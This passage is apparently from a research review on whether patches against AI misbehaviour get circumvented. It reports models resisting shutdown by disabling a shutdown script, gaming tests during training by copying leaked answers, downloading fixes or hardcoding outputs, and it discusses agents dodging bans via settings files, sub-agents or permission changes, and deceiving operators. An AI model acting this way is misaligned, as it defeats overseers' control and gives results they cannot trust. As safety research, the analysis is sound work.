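A patch of this kind can even fail without any change in the model. Suppose a model misbehaves equally often in chat and in agentic work, and a correction removes all of the misbehaviour in chat but only 30% of it in agentic work. If a tenth of the model's use is agentic, total misbehaviour falls by 93%. If customers later use the same model for agentic work nine times out of ten, the reduction is only 37%. The patch becomes less effective because use has shifted to where it is weak, even though nothing has searched for a way around it.

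If trained models rely on heuristics, patching them should be slow and incomplete rather than hopeless. When a correction misses a context, developers can add that context to the next round of training, and nothing in the model works against them. Their progress should accumulate, whereas in Yudkowsky's stories each patch just leads to the next problem. How reassuring this is depends on whether developers can find the gaps before a failure does serious damage.

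### The dispute over shutdown

A simple change of wording sometimes seems to remove a behaviour, and people disagree about what this means. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, asked thirteen models to solve a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it managed to continue with the problems anyway, for instance by disabling the shutdown script.

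*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user told them to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when the user added that this applied even if the task was unfinished. Its rate fell to 2% only when the user said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

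Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought the models were confused about which instruction took priority. They stated the priority explicitly and told the models to comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. It stayed at zero when they added that a more capable system would replace the model after shutdown, which should have brought out any strong drive to survive.

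A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, used o4-mini to repeat part of the comparison. With Palisade's wording, the model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs. With wording based on DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs, though a true rate of up to about 3% would be consistent with that result.

People who expect instrumental convergence reply that their theory never required a survival drive. They think a model that resists shutdown to finish its mathematics problems is doing what the theory predicts. The new wording makes obedience matter more than the task in this one case, but the model can still work out that staying on is useful. It might also find other unwanted actions useful, such as keeping a copy of its work where the user did not want one. A prompt would have to rule out these actions too, and nobody can list them all.

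The other side can answer that this makes the problem much easier. If the goal comes from the prompt, developers can put limits there too, and more capable models should understand those limits better. If a general instruction to do nothing the user would object to worked reliably, developers would not have to list every forbidden act. The other side would worry more about a model with its own goal that persists across tasks and that no prompt can override.

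Much depends on whether a general instruction would be enough, which these experiments do not settle. The successful prompts all mentioned shutdown, and the tests measured resistance to shutdown, so the results show that a clear patch can work in the case it was written for. To find out whether it generalizes, researchers would have to keep the same prompt and give the model some other forbidden way to finish its task.

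The ambiguity explanation also doesn't account for all of the results. According to BlueDot's write-up, Palisade found more resistance when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. If the models were only unsure which instruction mattered more, one might have expected less resistance in that case. However, Thorstad points out that most of the remaining resistance came from a single model, in a single task where resisting shutdown could do no significant harm. He considers this far too little evidence to show that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, which seems right, though it is also too little to show that they would not.

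### Looking for substitutes

Clear cases of a substitute are harder to find in this research than either of the other outcomes. *Beacon* (2025), a study of sycophancy, describes a "whack-a-mole" effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, most errors came from giving too much weight to the user's feelings. After the researchers added an instruction discouraging this, the model's accuracy fell from 88% to 78.67%, and a new error type, which the study labels "tone penalty", made up 31.25% of its errors.

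The instruction never blocked the original fault. Errors of that kind rose from about 7.5% to nearly 15% of all answers. The total number of mistakes also grew, and the original kind went from 62.5% to 68.75% of them. It seems more likely that the instruction made the model worse in general than that it caused displacement, with one kind of flattery replacing another.

The numbers game offers a better test because the model had another way to cheat. In another of their remedies, Khalifa and colleagues told the model during training not to modify the file containing the check. The instruction did not mention changing the target, which also earned the reward and which another model in the study had learned to do. The total rate of cheating, which would have included that method, stayed below 20%, so most of the cheating did not simply move to the nearest unblocked strategy.

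The remedy hurt the model's honest success rate, which settled near 40% with this instruction and fell to zero with a stricter version. A patch can therefore do a lot of damage even if the model doesn't develop a substitute for the behavior it blocks. The result comes from a single seven-billion-parameter model, which had been shown many examples of rewriting the check and may not have discovered that it could change the target instead. A more capable model would be more likely to discover this.

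The strongest case in current practice for one flaw replacing another concerns the reward used in training. A reward model may, for example, favour long answers because length often goes with quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing only this bias shifts training towards other features that the reward model also overvalues. Developers may not notice, because test scores can be the same whether the fix worked or another bias took over. The training process can find a new way to score well by trying many answers and reinforcing those with high scores, so the network itself does not have to search for one.

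## When training itself does the searching

Reinforcement learning is a form of search, since it generates many attempts at a task and strengthens the ones that score best. If developers block one way of earning the reward but keep training on the same reward, training will strengthen whatever unblocked behaviour still earns it. The network doesn't need to plan or have goals, so even a network made purely of contextual heuristics can show patch resistance.

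Suppose a coding model acts only from habit and never compares one method with another. On hard tasks it nearly always makes an honest attempt and fails, but once in 1,000 attempts it copies the answer from a file somebody left behind. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of copying, because copying earns reward and failing doesn't. After ten rounds the model copies about half the time, and after 17 rounds more than 99% of the time. If the developers had deleted the file beforehand, a one-in-1,000 habit of looking up answers online would have grown in the same way.

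Something close to this happened in *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a nine-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in existing software. Each task came with the project's Git history, a record of every change to the code, including the one that later fixed the bug. The model looked ahead in the history in about 5% of attempts at step 10 of training, and in 99% by step 200.

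Usually, more than one shortcut earns the reward. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a reward as a compressed version of what people want, which gives many different behaviours the same score. A flawed grader might rate a valid proof and a fabricated one equally. Blocking one unwanted behaviour doesn't reduce the reward for others with the same score.

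But training can only reinforce behaviour that the network produces. In the toy model of search, N is now the number of attempts in the whole training run. A run with 256 attempts per update makes about 51,000 attempts in 200 updates, so a one-in-10,000 behaviour would turn up about five times and a one-in-a-billion behaviour would almost certainly never appear. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for hacks.

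Blocking an exploit from the start of training may also keep a model from learning it. *SWE-Master* (2026) blocked attempts to retrieve solutions through Git throughout training. In a test without the block, the model's success rate fell slightly, from 61.4% to 58.4%. The paper suggests that the model had never learned to exploit Git because doing so had never helped it.

### Three places where search can occur

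The objection to patch resistance concerns how a trained network picks its actions. It doesn't cover the process that trained the network, and it doesn't always cover the software and written reasoning around it.

| Where the search occurs | What it compares | When a substitute can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Many attempts, scored by the reward | Over many updates, once some attempt has stumbled on it |
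| The network's own computation | Options that the network represents internally | At once, perhaps with no visible trace |
| Run time | Written-out ideas, trial commands or sampled answers | During a single task |

An agent that tries a command, sees it fail and tries another is searching at run time, even if each command comes from habit. *AuraForge* (2026) describes a possible example. Its developers hid the parts of a project's Git history that contained the answer, but agents kept exploiting the rest, which still included earlier versions of the same feature. The developers eventually removed the history entirely.

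These kinds of search can occur separately or together. Training can also produce the other kinds, since it will reinforce any reasoning that helps a model find shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reported a "light drive" to hack, which is what one would expect if training had done most of the searching.

### SocioHack

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. The researchers built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move the same loopholes to fictional worlds, such as a magical academy.

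In each system, a language model plays someone with something to gain. In the airline system, for example, it plays a traveller who earns points for reaching a destination cheaply. The model reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan, without being told to look for loopholes. A second AI model identifies the actions in the plan, applies fixed dynamics that the first model can't see, and calculates a score.

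One of its airline plans included "hidden city" ticketing, in which a traveller buys a cheaper ticket to a farther destination and gets off at the connection. It recommended carry-on luggage, because a checked bag would go on to the final destination, and warned against linking a frequent flyer account to such bookings. This one plan touched on loopholes that nine of the ten real amendments had closed.

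Whenever a plan succeeds through a loophole, the second AI writes a rule to close the loophole and adds it to the text the first model reads. A plan that breaks any of the accumulated rules gets no reward. Valid plans get more reward the higher they score, with a bonus for beating the best score so far. Training then continues for ten rounds of six plans each.

Liu and colleagues compared this with three methods that kept the model's weights frozen and had the same budget of 60 plans. In the first, one-pass sampling, the model wrote all its plans without seeing any new patches. In the second, it wrote them in rounds and saw its own growing list of patches, as the trained model did. The third, an evolutionary method, repeatedly combined and altered the best plans. The table shows the percentage of the known loopholes each method found.

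| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Planted loopholes, fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, one-pass sampling | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Frozen, shown its patches | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Frozen, evolutionary search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

### Where the search was

On the real regulations, the trained model found 61.25% of the loopholes and the frozen model found 42.81%. Both started from the same weights and could read the patches on their earlier plans. The main difference was that only the trained model kept learning, so training probably accounts for most of the 18-point gap.

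The frozen network saw the list of patches and did 11 points worse than one-pass sampling, which involved no new patches. If the network had been good at working out ways around a list of patches, seeing the list should have helped. The patches redirected the search effectively only when the weights could change in response.

Another test also suggests that the network wasn't choosing plans by their expected scores. The researchers showed it pairs of plans written for the same prompt, only one of which had scored points, and asked which would score higher. It was right only 53.7% of the time, and most of its slight edge over chance came from a tendency to pick whichever plan appeared first. The researchers take this as evidence that the network was not just exploiting the simulator's quirks. That seems too strong, because training could reinforce a plan that exploits a quirk even if the network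 couldn't identify why the plan scored well. The result is better evidence that the network judged its own plans poorly, though it might have used knowledge that it couldn't express in an answer.

The other results in the table weaken the case for training. One-pass sampling found more than half of the real loopholes, so the untrained network could already find many of them, and training added only 7.5 points. In the fictional worlds, the trained model did 8.5 points worse than one-pass sampling and barely better than the frozen model with the patches. Liu and colleagues suggest that the invented systems center on a planted loophole, which leaves little to find after the first success, whereas real regulations have several interacting weaknesses. Alternatively, the network's original training data may have described the real loopholes, and the later training may have made it more likely to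 mention them.

The frozen model was also at a disadvantage because the researchers had switched off its extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, it might have found more ways around each patch at run time. The experiment therefore suggests where the search took place in this set-up, but the result could differ for a network that reasons more.

### Larger penalties and longer training

The scoring systems already included penalties, such as 100 points for a suspended social media account. The researchers multiplied them by up to 20, which would make that penalty 2,000 points. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the known ones. A likely reason is that a good loophole avoids the penalized outcome, so a larger penalty doesn't lower its score.

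Changes to the training procedure also had little effect. In three of the regulations, the model normally found 70% of the loopholes. Making its outputs less varied reduced this to 57%, and making them more varied raised it to 80%. This fits the idea that training selects from whatever the network happens to produce. However, the less varied model is also less likely to find good honest plans.

The researchers then extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the real regulations. Loopholes kept accumulating, with counts ranging from 12 in the rules on basketball salaries to 65 in the airline system. In the pharmaceutical system, the early patches followed the order of real reforms. They closed a loophole that the US Congress had closed in 2003, then restricted payments to delay cheaper generic drugs, a practice the Supreme Court had opened to challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled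 bills that Congress has not passed.

Patching reduced what the model could gain in these long runs, even though the model kept producing variations on earlier exploits. The best scores usually came early, and in four of the five systems the pass rate in the final round was 0%, so by then the model seems to have produced no valid plans. Liu and colleagues found that later, low-scoring plans often kept the mechanism of an earlier exploit in more compliant-looking wording.

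The researchers conclude that exploitation persists unless a patch repairs the reward itself. The experiment supports only part of this, because they never repaired a reward to see whether exploitation would stop. The institutions were also all simulated, without courts or competitors. One AI model simulated the outcomes, wrote the patches and judged which loopholes matched the real amendments. Its matching judgments agreed with the human labels in 93 of 100 cases, which supports the percentages in the table but doesn't show whether the plans would work in real life.

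### Leaked answers in ordinary training

Training runs not designed to test patches also provide evidence. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter models on a mixture of programming and office tasks. One type of task required the model to add features to existing software, and it earned a reward only if all the tests passed. The developers had removed the relevant code, but models found copies in build folders, parallel source directories, installation archives and package caches. In bug-fixing tasks, they took answers from the Git history.

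In one early run, 12.33% of all attempts at the feature tasks used such a copy, but these made up 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The second figure is more worrying because training reinforces rewarded attempts, including those that involved cheating.

In response, the team deleted the revealing history, the build files and the spare copies from the environment, and protected the test files against tampering. Zhang and colleagues don't give a rate of cheating after these changes, so the case shows that a single reward supported several routes to the same answer, but not whether closing them all ended the cheating.

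In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of AI agents in 147 environments and audited their behaviour every one to three days. After they had removed the Git history that exposed answers, one audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The researchers write that closing one route often displaced the hack. Such displacement was hard to find in experiments on correcting finished models, but here it occurred during ordinary training.

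It isn't clear which kind of search was responsible. Training may have strengthened a habit of using GitHub, or an agent may have found the history empty and thought of GitHub on the spot. In either case, later updates would favour the new route because of the large difference in reward. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for MIRI, Rogero (2026) concludes more pessimistically from recent cases that models may cheat more severely when something blocks the easier paths.

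Patching can eventually close every exploit that a search finds, though. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using a dedicated AI agent to attack the model's training environments. The agent found many exploits that the developers had not seen during training. They fixed these and reran the agent until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. This is good evidence that displacement needn't go on forever in a restricted environment, although a more capable model might still find something the attacking agent missed.

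### Patching a behaviour and repairing the reward

Patching a behaviour removes one way of earning a reward or makes it less worthwhile, whereas repairing the reward changes what earns it, so that the unwanted result is no longer rewarded however the model achieves it. Zhang and colleagues' clean-up was a patch, because the model would still have earned full reward for copying the answer if it had found another copy.

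In one *Avalon-M1* environment, agents had to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. So many of the tests expected an error that printing "error" every time earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. Developers could forbid a program from always printing "error", but a program that did so for all but one input would satisfy the ban and earn nearly as much. For most faults like this, Zarov and colleagues changed the scoring so that a program had to distinguish valid inputs from invalid ones. A program that always or never prints "error" then earns about nothing.

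A scoring rule can also block one shortcut and still reward another. In a cryptography task, the score multiplied a program's success rate on valid inputs by its success rate on invalid ones. A program that always gave the same answer scored zero, because it got one group entirely wrong. But a program that guessed at random got half of each group right and scored a quarter of the maximum. The researchers calculated that this was about eight times the score of their own partial solution.

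Sometimes a repair has to stop agents from preparing the shortcut in advance. In another task, agents had to write a compiler, which translates programs into a form a computer can run. One agent ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table. The environment already tested submissions on altered copies of the programs, but these differed only in names and spacing, which the table ignored. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. Deeper alterations made it fail 98.6% of the time. The complete fix was to generate new programs for each test, so that no agent could have stored their results.

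Zhang and colleagues had a similar experience with a different fault. An AI grader in their office tasks was too lenient about malformed commands, and it gave one attempt full marks even though the system had rejected 90 of its commands. The fault spread until it affected every attempt at these tasks in a training step. The team returned to an earlier version of the model and deducted 0.1 points for each error, but the problem came back. They went back again and shortened the tasks, but training still collapsed. It stayed stable for the remaining 100 steps only after they ended each attempt at its first malformed command and gave it no reward.

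Unlike the small deduction, the final rule left no faulty attempts worth reinforcing. It worked partly because a computer can recognize a malformed command with certainty. Few things developers care about are that easy to check. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 bug-fixing tasks and found that in 30% of them, a plausible but wrong solution would still earn full reward. Strengthening the tests improved the trained model's performance on new problems, but each set of tests had to be repaired separately.

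Leaked answers are harder to deal with through the reward, because a copied solution may be correct. The reward would have to depend on how the model obtained the solution. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a monitor that examines the commands and network use in each attempt and corrects the reward when success seems to have depended on a shortcut. If the monitor misses some kinds of shortcut, however, training will favour those, so training can get around this repair too.

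AI developers still have an advantage over the regulators whose rules appear in SocioHack, because developers choose the reward. A regulator can close a loophole but usually can't stop a company from seeking profit. Developers can also finish reward training before they apply a patch, as in many of the experiments on correcting models, so that nothing continues to reward the old behaviour. But if they train the next model with the same reward, the selection starts again, and patching the previous model's weights won't prevent this.

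Training also responds only to the results of attempts already made. It can keep finding new ways to cheat on tests because models attempt the tests thousands of times and cheating is rewarded immediately, but it can't directly select a plan to escape human control that no attempt has carried out. If developers blocked such a plan, a substitute would have to come from search by the network, from search at run time, or from a more general habit that training had strengthened for some other reason.

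## How much goal-directed search makes patches fail

If training has never rewarded a substitute for a blocked behaviour, only the trained system can come up with one. People disagree about how goal-directed it would have to be. Some arguments assume a system that cares only about final outcomes, while others assume only that it cares about outcomes among other things. Soares mainly emphasises general problem-solving skill, because a skilled system may treat a ban as another obstacle to get around.

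Suppose an AI agent has to repair a program until it passes a set of automatic tests, and one test keeps failing. In earlier jobs the agent dealt with failing tests by editing the test file, so the developers now tell it to leave that file alone. The agent could still switch the test off in a settings file, write the expected answer into the program, or start a second agent that edits the test file for it. It could also keep looking for the bug, or report that it has failed.

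### Caring only about the end result

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls a preference consequentialist if it concerns the state of the world after a course of action has ended, especially long afterward. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. A pure consequentialist has only consequentialist preferences, and an impure one has both kinds. Arbital uses "consequentialist" more broadly, for any system that chooses actions by their expected results.

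If the agent is a pure consequentialist whose only goal is to have a record of passed tests when the job is over, it will edit the file despite the ban whenever it expects to get away with it. The developers might add the goal that the file match the original at the end. The agent could then edit the file, run the tests, save the result and restore the original text. A preference about the final state doesn't rule out anything that the agent undoes before the end.

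Patches would therefore be very fragile in a pure consequentialist, but it's unclear who expects AI to be one. Byrnes first attributed that expectation to Yudkowsky, at least as a strong default for superintelligent AI. Jeremy Gillen objected that Yudkowsky never said this. Gillen said nobody he knew had argued that rational agents care only about the distant future, and he pointed out that people spend money on theme parks even though money is useful for almost any later goal. Byrnes was not persuaded, but he added a note to his essay that he might be misreading Yudkowsky. Someone who rejects patch resistance because real AI won't be a pure consequentialist may therefore be rejecting a view that Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of patch resistance, doesn't hold.

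Byrnes also answers arguments for expecting AIs to be pure consequentialists. One is that pure consequentialists would outcompete all other AIs. He replies that the mathematician John von Neumann was not a pure consequentialist, yet an AI comparable to a million sped-up copies of him could prevent any rival from existing. Another is that when an AI reflects on itself, its consequentialist preferences would override its other preferences, much as Soares expects reflection to reshape an AI's shards. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, or at least overstated. He says people who make the argument sometimes treat "optimization pressure" as an outside force, when it can only come from the AI's own preferences.

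Byrnes takes the remaining argument more seriously. Training favours whatever earns the most reward, and a system that explicitly pursues reward may earn the most. In the example, if the reward counts only passed tests, respecting the ban only makes reward harder to earn. Byrnes calls this worry real and scary for the brain-like AI he expects, given the reward functions people normally use. He thinks human compassion and norm-following come from a different kind of reward function, which researchers don't yet know how to write for an AI.

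### What coherence theorems leave open

Yudkowsky has also argued that powerful AI will look like a maximizer, based on coherence theorems, which are results in decision theory about agents whose preferences break certain rules. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the item they started with and less money. An agent that avoids all such losses acts as if it were maximizing a utility function. If a capable AI must be coherent in this sense, it may seem that it can't simply follow a rule.

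Any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a function can give one point to every history of the world in which the agent does exactly what it actually does, and no points to any other history. An agent that leaves the test file alone and reports its failure, an agent that switches the test off, and a rock each get the maximum score on their own function of this kind. Developers therefore can't tell which of these they have from coherence alone. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* similarly points out that fitting a utility function to a system's behaviour afterwards is very different from showing that the system works by optimizing a fixed one. Only a system that actually compares options would look for a replacement when a patch removes the option it prefers.

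The theorems constrain behaviour only once someone specifies what the utility function depends on. In Yudkowsky's hospital example, the decision-maker cares only about the number of lives saved, so inconsistent spending means that people die whom the same budget could have saved. If the decision-maker also cared about how the hospital spent its money, the same choices might be consistent. Gillen agrees that the argument needs such assumptions. He thinks that for advanced AI they come from its usefulness, since a system that completes certain tasks despite a very wide range of obstacles can't have just any goal.

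The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, adds that the theorems don't mention time. An honest agent may refuse to tell a lie now even if this will lead it to tell five lies later, so it isn't minimizing lies. One could still describe it as maximizing a new utility function at each moment, about not lying at that moment, and Carlsmith sees nothing in the theorems that rules this out. He also notes that even if following rules exposes an agent to some losses, they may be small, just as people who want to get ahead usually gain less from making their preferences more consistent than from taking a public speaking class.

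Another commenter under Byrnes's essay raises a stronger worry. The commenter accepts that an AI could value what happens along the way, but expects a utility function with all the right properties to be complicated, and so unlikely to emerge from training. The optimists would answer that a network may have already learned complicated concepts from human writing. Coherence theorems don't support either side, because the dispute is about how networks learn.

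### Following a rule and pursuing a goal

Byrnes and Gillen both expect advanced AI to be an impure consequentialist. Byrnes strongly expects superintelligent AI to have some consequentialist preferences, because the best way to achieve ambitious things is to want them achieved. But he objects to picturing its other preferences as rules that it follows grudgingly while searching for loopholes. For example, someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend may apply all their intelligence and creativity to being one.

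Gillen replied that sincerity doesn't solve the problem. An agent that sincerely wants to keep a rule but also has other goals will look for plans that achieve those goals without breaking the rule. Some of those plans will look like loopholes to everyone else, but Gillen said that to the agent "they aren't loopholes, they're clever ways to achieve all goals."

The table illustrates his point with the test file example, using invented numbers. Passing the tests is worth 10 points to the agent. Honest work has a 40% chance of success, so its expected value is 4 points. An aversion takes 20 points off any plan it covers.

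| Plan | Wants only to pass | Also averse to editing the test file | Also averse to faking a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep looking for the bug | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Edit the test file | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Switch the test off in the settings | 10 | 10 | −10 |

An agent averse to editing the test file edits the settings file instead, because that plan satisfies everything it cares about. Doubling the aversion wouldn't change this, because the aversion doesn't apply to the settings file. An agent that didn't care about the ban would edit the test file. Nearest unblocked strategies therefore tend to come from systems that care about the block.

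Gillen compares a rule of this kind to disgust at picking up insects. People who feel it are usually happy for someone else to pick up the insect, and they might be glad to lose the disgust if it got in the way of their other goals. An agent with a similar aversion to editing the file could start a second agent to edit it. Gillen thinks an aversion to murder seems more robust because people also care about the suffering and death that murder causes. An AI that wanted more people to stay alive would pass this on to an AI it built, while one that merely minded committing murder itself wouldn't necessarily pass on that aversion.

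### Wanting something to stay true

Byrnes answered that an AI could want the world to keep a certain property continuously, which is neither a rule about the AI's own actions nor a goal for the distant future. For an AI that wants a person to have power eventually, the best plan might be to lock them up somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible and hand it over later. That plan fails if the AI wants the person to have power the whole time, because locking them up takes their power away.

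The agent in the example might similarly want the tests to show, at every moment, whether the program works. Editing the file and restoring it afterwards would violate this preference, as would switching the test off. Because the preference doesn't depend on who does the editing, getting a second agent to make the edit would also violate it, and the agent would want any successor to share it. Byrnes adds that such a preference doesn't produce full-strength instrumental convergence, since it isn't only about the distant future. He calls it a toy example and doesn't propose it as a plan for making AI safe.

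Gillen agreed that goals like this would be stable, but he would still call them consequentialist, because what the agent does depends mainly on the consequences. He had noticed that the versions of a principle with the fewest loopholes tend to look like goals about consequences. Byrnes was less sure that a principle about one's own conduct has to leave loopholes, because people's notion of responsibility extends to what they build. For example, someone who builds a robot to kill a friend has been a bad friend.

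This exchange suggests that the breadth of a patch matters more than whether it is a rule or a goal. "Never fake a pass" is a rule, and in the table it works as well as a preference for informative tests would. The ban on editing one file fails because it is much narrower than the developers' reason for it.

Broad preferences have drawbacks too. If a test is wrong, an agent that wants informative tests would have a reason to edit the file that the developers told it to leave alone. It might also resist if they decide to retire the tests. In both cases, the agent would be substituting its judgment for theirs, which is a risk with any patch that gives a system a goal to pursue rather than a restriction on what it can do.

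### Skills that recombine

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares (2023) responds to researchers who hope to train AI not to deceive people, arguing that even a well-trained aversion to deception might fail. If deceiving the operators would serve an AI's aims, he argues, that is a fact about the world, and a good general problem-solver is good at finding and using such facts. In his view, deception is therefore not a simple property of certain thoughts that training can remove.

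The skills may each be harmless and useful on their own, such as looking at a problem from another angle, or solving a simpler version and applying the solution to the original. As an AI gets better at combining them, it has more ways to get the benefits of deception, and some of these won't resemble anything it has learned to avoid. Developers can train an AI to avoid obvious deception without making it much less useful, but training it not to combine useful skills in new ways would severely limit what it can do. Soares adds that the skills could develop gradually on harmless problems and then suddenly produce deception, so early success would be weak evidence that the training had worked.

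This could happen in the example even if the agent has no interest in cheating. The developers enforce their ban by making the test file read-only, and a routine step in the agent's work, such as reformatting every file in the project, fails with the message "permission denied". In thousands of earlier tasks, that message meant someone had set up the machine badly, and the agent learned to change the permissions or work on a copy. If it does the same here, it gets around the ban using skills its developers wanted it to have.

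Soares's argument still requires the AI to have aims, but they can be as modest and local as finishing the current task. He sees two ways to prevent deception. Developers could build an AI whose aims deception really wouldn't serve, or they could make sure that its skills never combine to produce deception. He thinks the second would take far more understanding of an AI's thinking than people expect.

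Byrnes's remark about the good friend, also made in reply to Soares, points to a weakness in this argument. A system can use general skills to pursue whatever it wants. If an agent wants not to fake a pass, the ability to look at its plan from another angle may help it notice that changing the permissions would let it fake one. Soares's argument is much stronger against a patch that only makes an AI avoid certain thoughts. Such a patch is itself a contextual heuristic, so it may not apply when the AI reaches the same result in an unfamiliar way, and it may be least reliable in a network that has begun to solve problems more generally.

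### Whether long tasks train persistence

Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, also from 2023, responds to the many people who have pointed out that language models don't seem to want much. He uses "wanting" to mean only that a system keeps returning to some target whatever gets in its way, and he makes no claim about feelings or mechanisms. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

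Soares thinks that this kind of wanting and the ability to complete long tasks are more or less the same thing. Long projects run into unforeseen obstacles, and a system that switched to a new target after each one would rarely finish. Both the wanting and the ability come in degrees. He worries that people who try to shut such a system down become another obstacle. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* attributes a similar expectation to Yudkowsky. In its example, a researcher carefully trains a system to be honest and to act in ways the researcher approves of, but underestimates how pervasive consequentialism is, and scaling the system up ends in disaster.

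Models can complete much longer tasks than they could when Soares wrote. The evaluation organization METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

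A rough calculation shows why completing long tasks might require persistence. If a task presents one serious obstacle per hour, and failing to get past any one of them ends the attempt, a model has to overcome 50% of obstacles to complete a one-hour task half the time. For a 20-hour task, it has to overcome about 97%. Real agents can often go back and try again, so the true requirement is probably lower, but it would still rise with the length of the task.

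*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) also provides some direct evidence. It starts from the hypothesis that long tasks depend on persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and tests models on simple exercises for these traits. Scores on one adaptability exercise, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. These results are preliminary, and the correlation doesn't show that adaptability causes success on SWE-bench, because better models tend to do better at most things.

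None of this shows what a persistent agent does when the obstacle is a ban. A builder may be good at finding another supplier when the timber doesn't arrive and still never think of stealing it. Shen's small model learned to obey a strict limit on requests and still use extra requests when it had permission, so training can teach at least some systems to treat limits differently from other obstacles. But the training has to include limits. If agents practise on long tasks where every obstacle is an accident and only completion earns reward, they have no reason to learn the difference.

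The goal may also come from outside the model. Critics of Soares's essay pointed out that if people keep asking a language model how to reach some goal despite the latest obstacle, the people and the model together meet his definition of wanting, yet the people can change the goal whenever they like. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes a similar distinction. It argues that AI agents will be good at getting around obstacles and may even pursue goals that extend beyond the current session, such as getting a user to a meeting next Thursday. But it finds little reason to expect a model to keep one fixed set of goals from task to task, as the usual stories of AI takeover require.

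Soares's definition covers both cases, but they have different consequences for patches. The agent with the test file has the goal of passing the tests only because someone gave it the task that morning, but that goal is enough to lead it to the settings file. A patch against a narrow kind of cheating could therefore fail even in a system with no lasting goals. A patch meant to stop a system from hiding from its developers for months would be harder for the system to get around without a goal that lasted as long, though a large enough task could supply one.

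Byrnes's review of Soares's essay lists some reasons why agents capable of long tasks need not be disastrous. An AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and integrity could win when the two conflict. Developers might design the desire to finish so that betraying people never seems attractive. They could also keep humans involved instead of building fully autonomous agents, despite the economic pressure to build them. Byrnes considers all of these difficult.

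### Turning an option down

The hope that a desire for integrity could win depends on agents not always doing what would be useful to them. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that discussions of instrumental convergence often ignore this. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that AI will disempower humanity would have to show that AI cares too little about such things to be deterred, and he finds that the leading arguments don't show this.

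Gillen's point about murder applies here too. The concern for other people that keeps Thorstad from robbing banks also keeps him from forging cheques and robbing his neighbours. Someone whose only scruple was about robbing banks would be a much better model of a patched AI. Thorstad offers some evidence that language models have broader scruples. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused, on the grounds that its goal would be to reduce suffering. This shows that the model can recognize a bad plan when someone describes it, but an agent at work has to recognize a bad plan that it has come up with itself, while under pressure to finish its task.

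Carlsmith argues more fully from the same gap. He accepts that some AIs will pursue long-term results, since people will ask them to, and that this gives them some reason to seek power. He wants them to reject dangerous options anyway, because of the nature of the actions rather than their consequences. An AI motivated this way would check each plan and discard any that breaks its instructions or involves lying.

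Carlsmith expects motives that reject bad options to tolerate more error than long-term goals do. He compares them to image classifiers, which recognize cats in somewhat inhuman ways but usually get a new photograph right. Asking for the most catlike image possible would test the same concept much more harshly. A person with a basic standard of honesty rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action available. An AI with a slightly odd concept of honesty could therefore still be safe if it sorts the options it actually meets roughly correctly.

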